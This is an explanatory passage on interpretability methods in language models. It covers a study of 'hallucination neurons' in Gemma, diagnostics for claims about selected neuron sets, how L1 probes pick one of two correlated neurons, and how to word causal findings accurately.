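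Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They replicated the detection result, with a probe on only nine of Gemma's 348,160 MLP neurons achieving an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions from web searches.

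The causal effect was small. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more. The significance test compared the model with the selected neurons zeroed to the normal model, not to the model with random neurons zeroed.

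The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. The model may have guessed less often and lost some lucky guesses. Suppressing the neurons may also have damaged the model more generally, but Cavus and colleagues did not test whether it kept its other abilities.

### Five checks on a selected set

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for any claim that a behaviour sits in a few neurons. The table gives the results for Gemma, with overlap measured as IoU except in the third row.

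| Diagnostic | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with one outside | 19 of 22 did |
| Stability when one resamples the training data | Average overlap between selections below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 probes | Less than half of the L1 selection is among the top L2 neurons | 0% to 25% |
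| Intervention on random neurons from the same layers | The controls have a similar effect | 48.2% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for the selected neurons |
| Overlap between datasets and models | Overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets and 0.23 between models |

The 22 neurons are the total from separate selections on the three datasets, and no neuron was selected on all three. The selections for biomedical questions and web questions shared no neurons, yet a probe trained on the web questions detected false biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.81. The information it used must therefore be available from different neurons.

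Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are rules of thumb, and five resamples per dataset give only a rough measure of stability. The selections for TriviaQA and the biomedical questions share four neurons, far more than chance would produce among 348,160. So the selections are not arbitrary, but the results are weak evidence that hallucination happens in these particular neurons.

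### Why L1 picks one neuron and drops its neighbour

Strong correlations between neurons explain most of this instability. These studies use logistic regression, but the same thing happens in linear regression, where the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose two neurons, A and B, have activations on the same scale and a correlation of 0.95 with each other. A's correlation with the label is 0.50 and B's is 0.48. With an L1 penalty of 0.20, a neuron gets a nonzero weight only if it has a correlation above 0.20 with the part of the label that the other neurons have not explained.

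- A enters with a weight of 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.
- A has now explained most of what B could add. B's remaining correlation with the label is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195.
- This is just below 0.20, so B gets a weight of exactly zero.

In another sample of the same size, B's correlation might be 0.50 and A's 0.48. The probe would then select B and drop A. Its predictions would hardly change, because the two neurons carry nearly the same information, but a list of "hallucination neurons" would include B instead of A. A comparable L2 penalty gives both neurons sizeable weights, about 0.27 and 0.19 in the original sample, which is why the two kinds of probe can disagree so much.

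A neuron's absence from an L1 selection is not evidence that it is irrelevant. The high redundancy that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT and XLNet suggests that near-duplicate neurons are common. To test whether it matters to the model which of two near-duplicates, A or B, is selected, one can intervene on each separately and on both together. Cavus and colleagues suggest, but have not yet run, a related control that ablates neurons strongly correlated with the selected ones instead of random neurons.

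Non-unique selection also affects methods other than L1 probes. Eswar and colleagues could install refusal with largely different sets of weight rows, depending on the attribution method. For both kinds of result, "a set of neurons that" is more accurate than "the neurons that".

### How to word a finding

A finding is easiest to check if it specifies the model, the inputs, the intervention and the size of the effect. The table shows four claims rewritten this way.

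| Too strong | What the test supports |
|---|---|
| These four neurons store Ireland's capital. | Setting about four neurons per fact to zero lowered BERT's probability for the correct answer by 29% on average. |
| GPT-2 keeps each fact in several places. | In GPT-2, suppressing every selected group of neurons for a fact lowered the answer's probability far more than suppressing some of them. |
| This neuron is the model's concept of Obama. | In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying one neuron's activation by −3 removed most recall of facts about Obama and almost none about Trump. |
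| Gemma has nine hallucination neurons. | A probe on nine neurons predicted false answers to trivia questions, and other neurons carry much of the same information. |

The wording of a claim should match the experiment behind it. A probe can show that a component's activity "predicts" something, and an intervention can show that the component "changes" the output. Calling a component "necessary" requires an ablation that breaks the behaviour, and the claim should state which value replaced the component's activations. Calling it "sufficient" requires an intervention that produces the behaviour in a run where it was absent, a description of what the rest of the network was doing, and a comparison with control neurons. Saying that it "represents" something requires a test on varied inputs, including some chosen to try to disprove the description.

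Describing a neuron as "the only" one involved requires a search for alternatives, using resampled data, a second selection method and interventions on close correlates. Saying that a neuron "stores" a fact requires the most evidence. A researcher would have to show that the information is missing from the neuron's input, that the neuron's output weights supply it, and that changing those weights changes the network's recall of the fact in new wordings without affecting unrelated facts. Until then, it is accurate to say that the neuron "influences the recall of" the fact, which is enough for many practical purposes.
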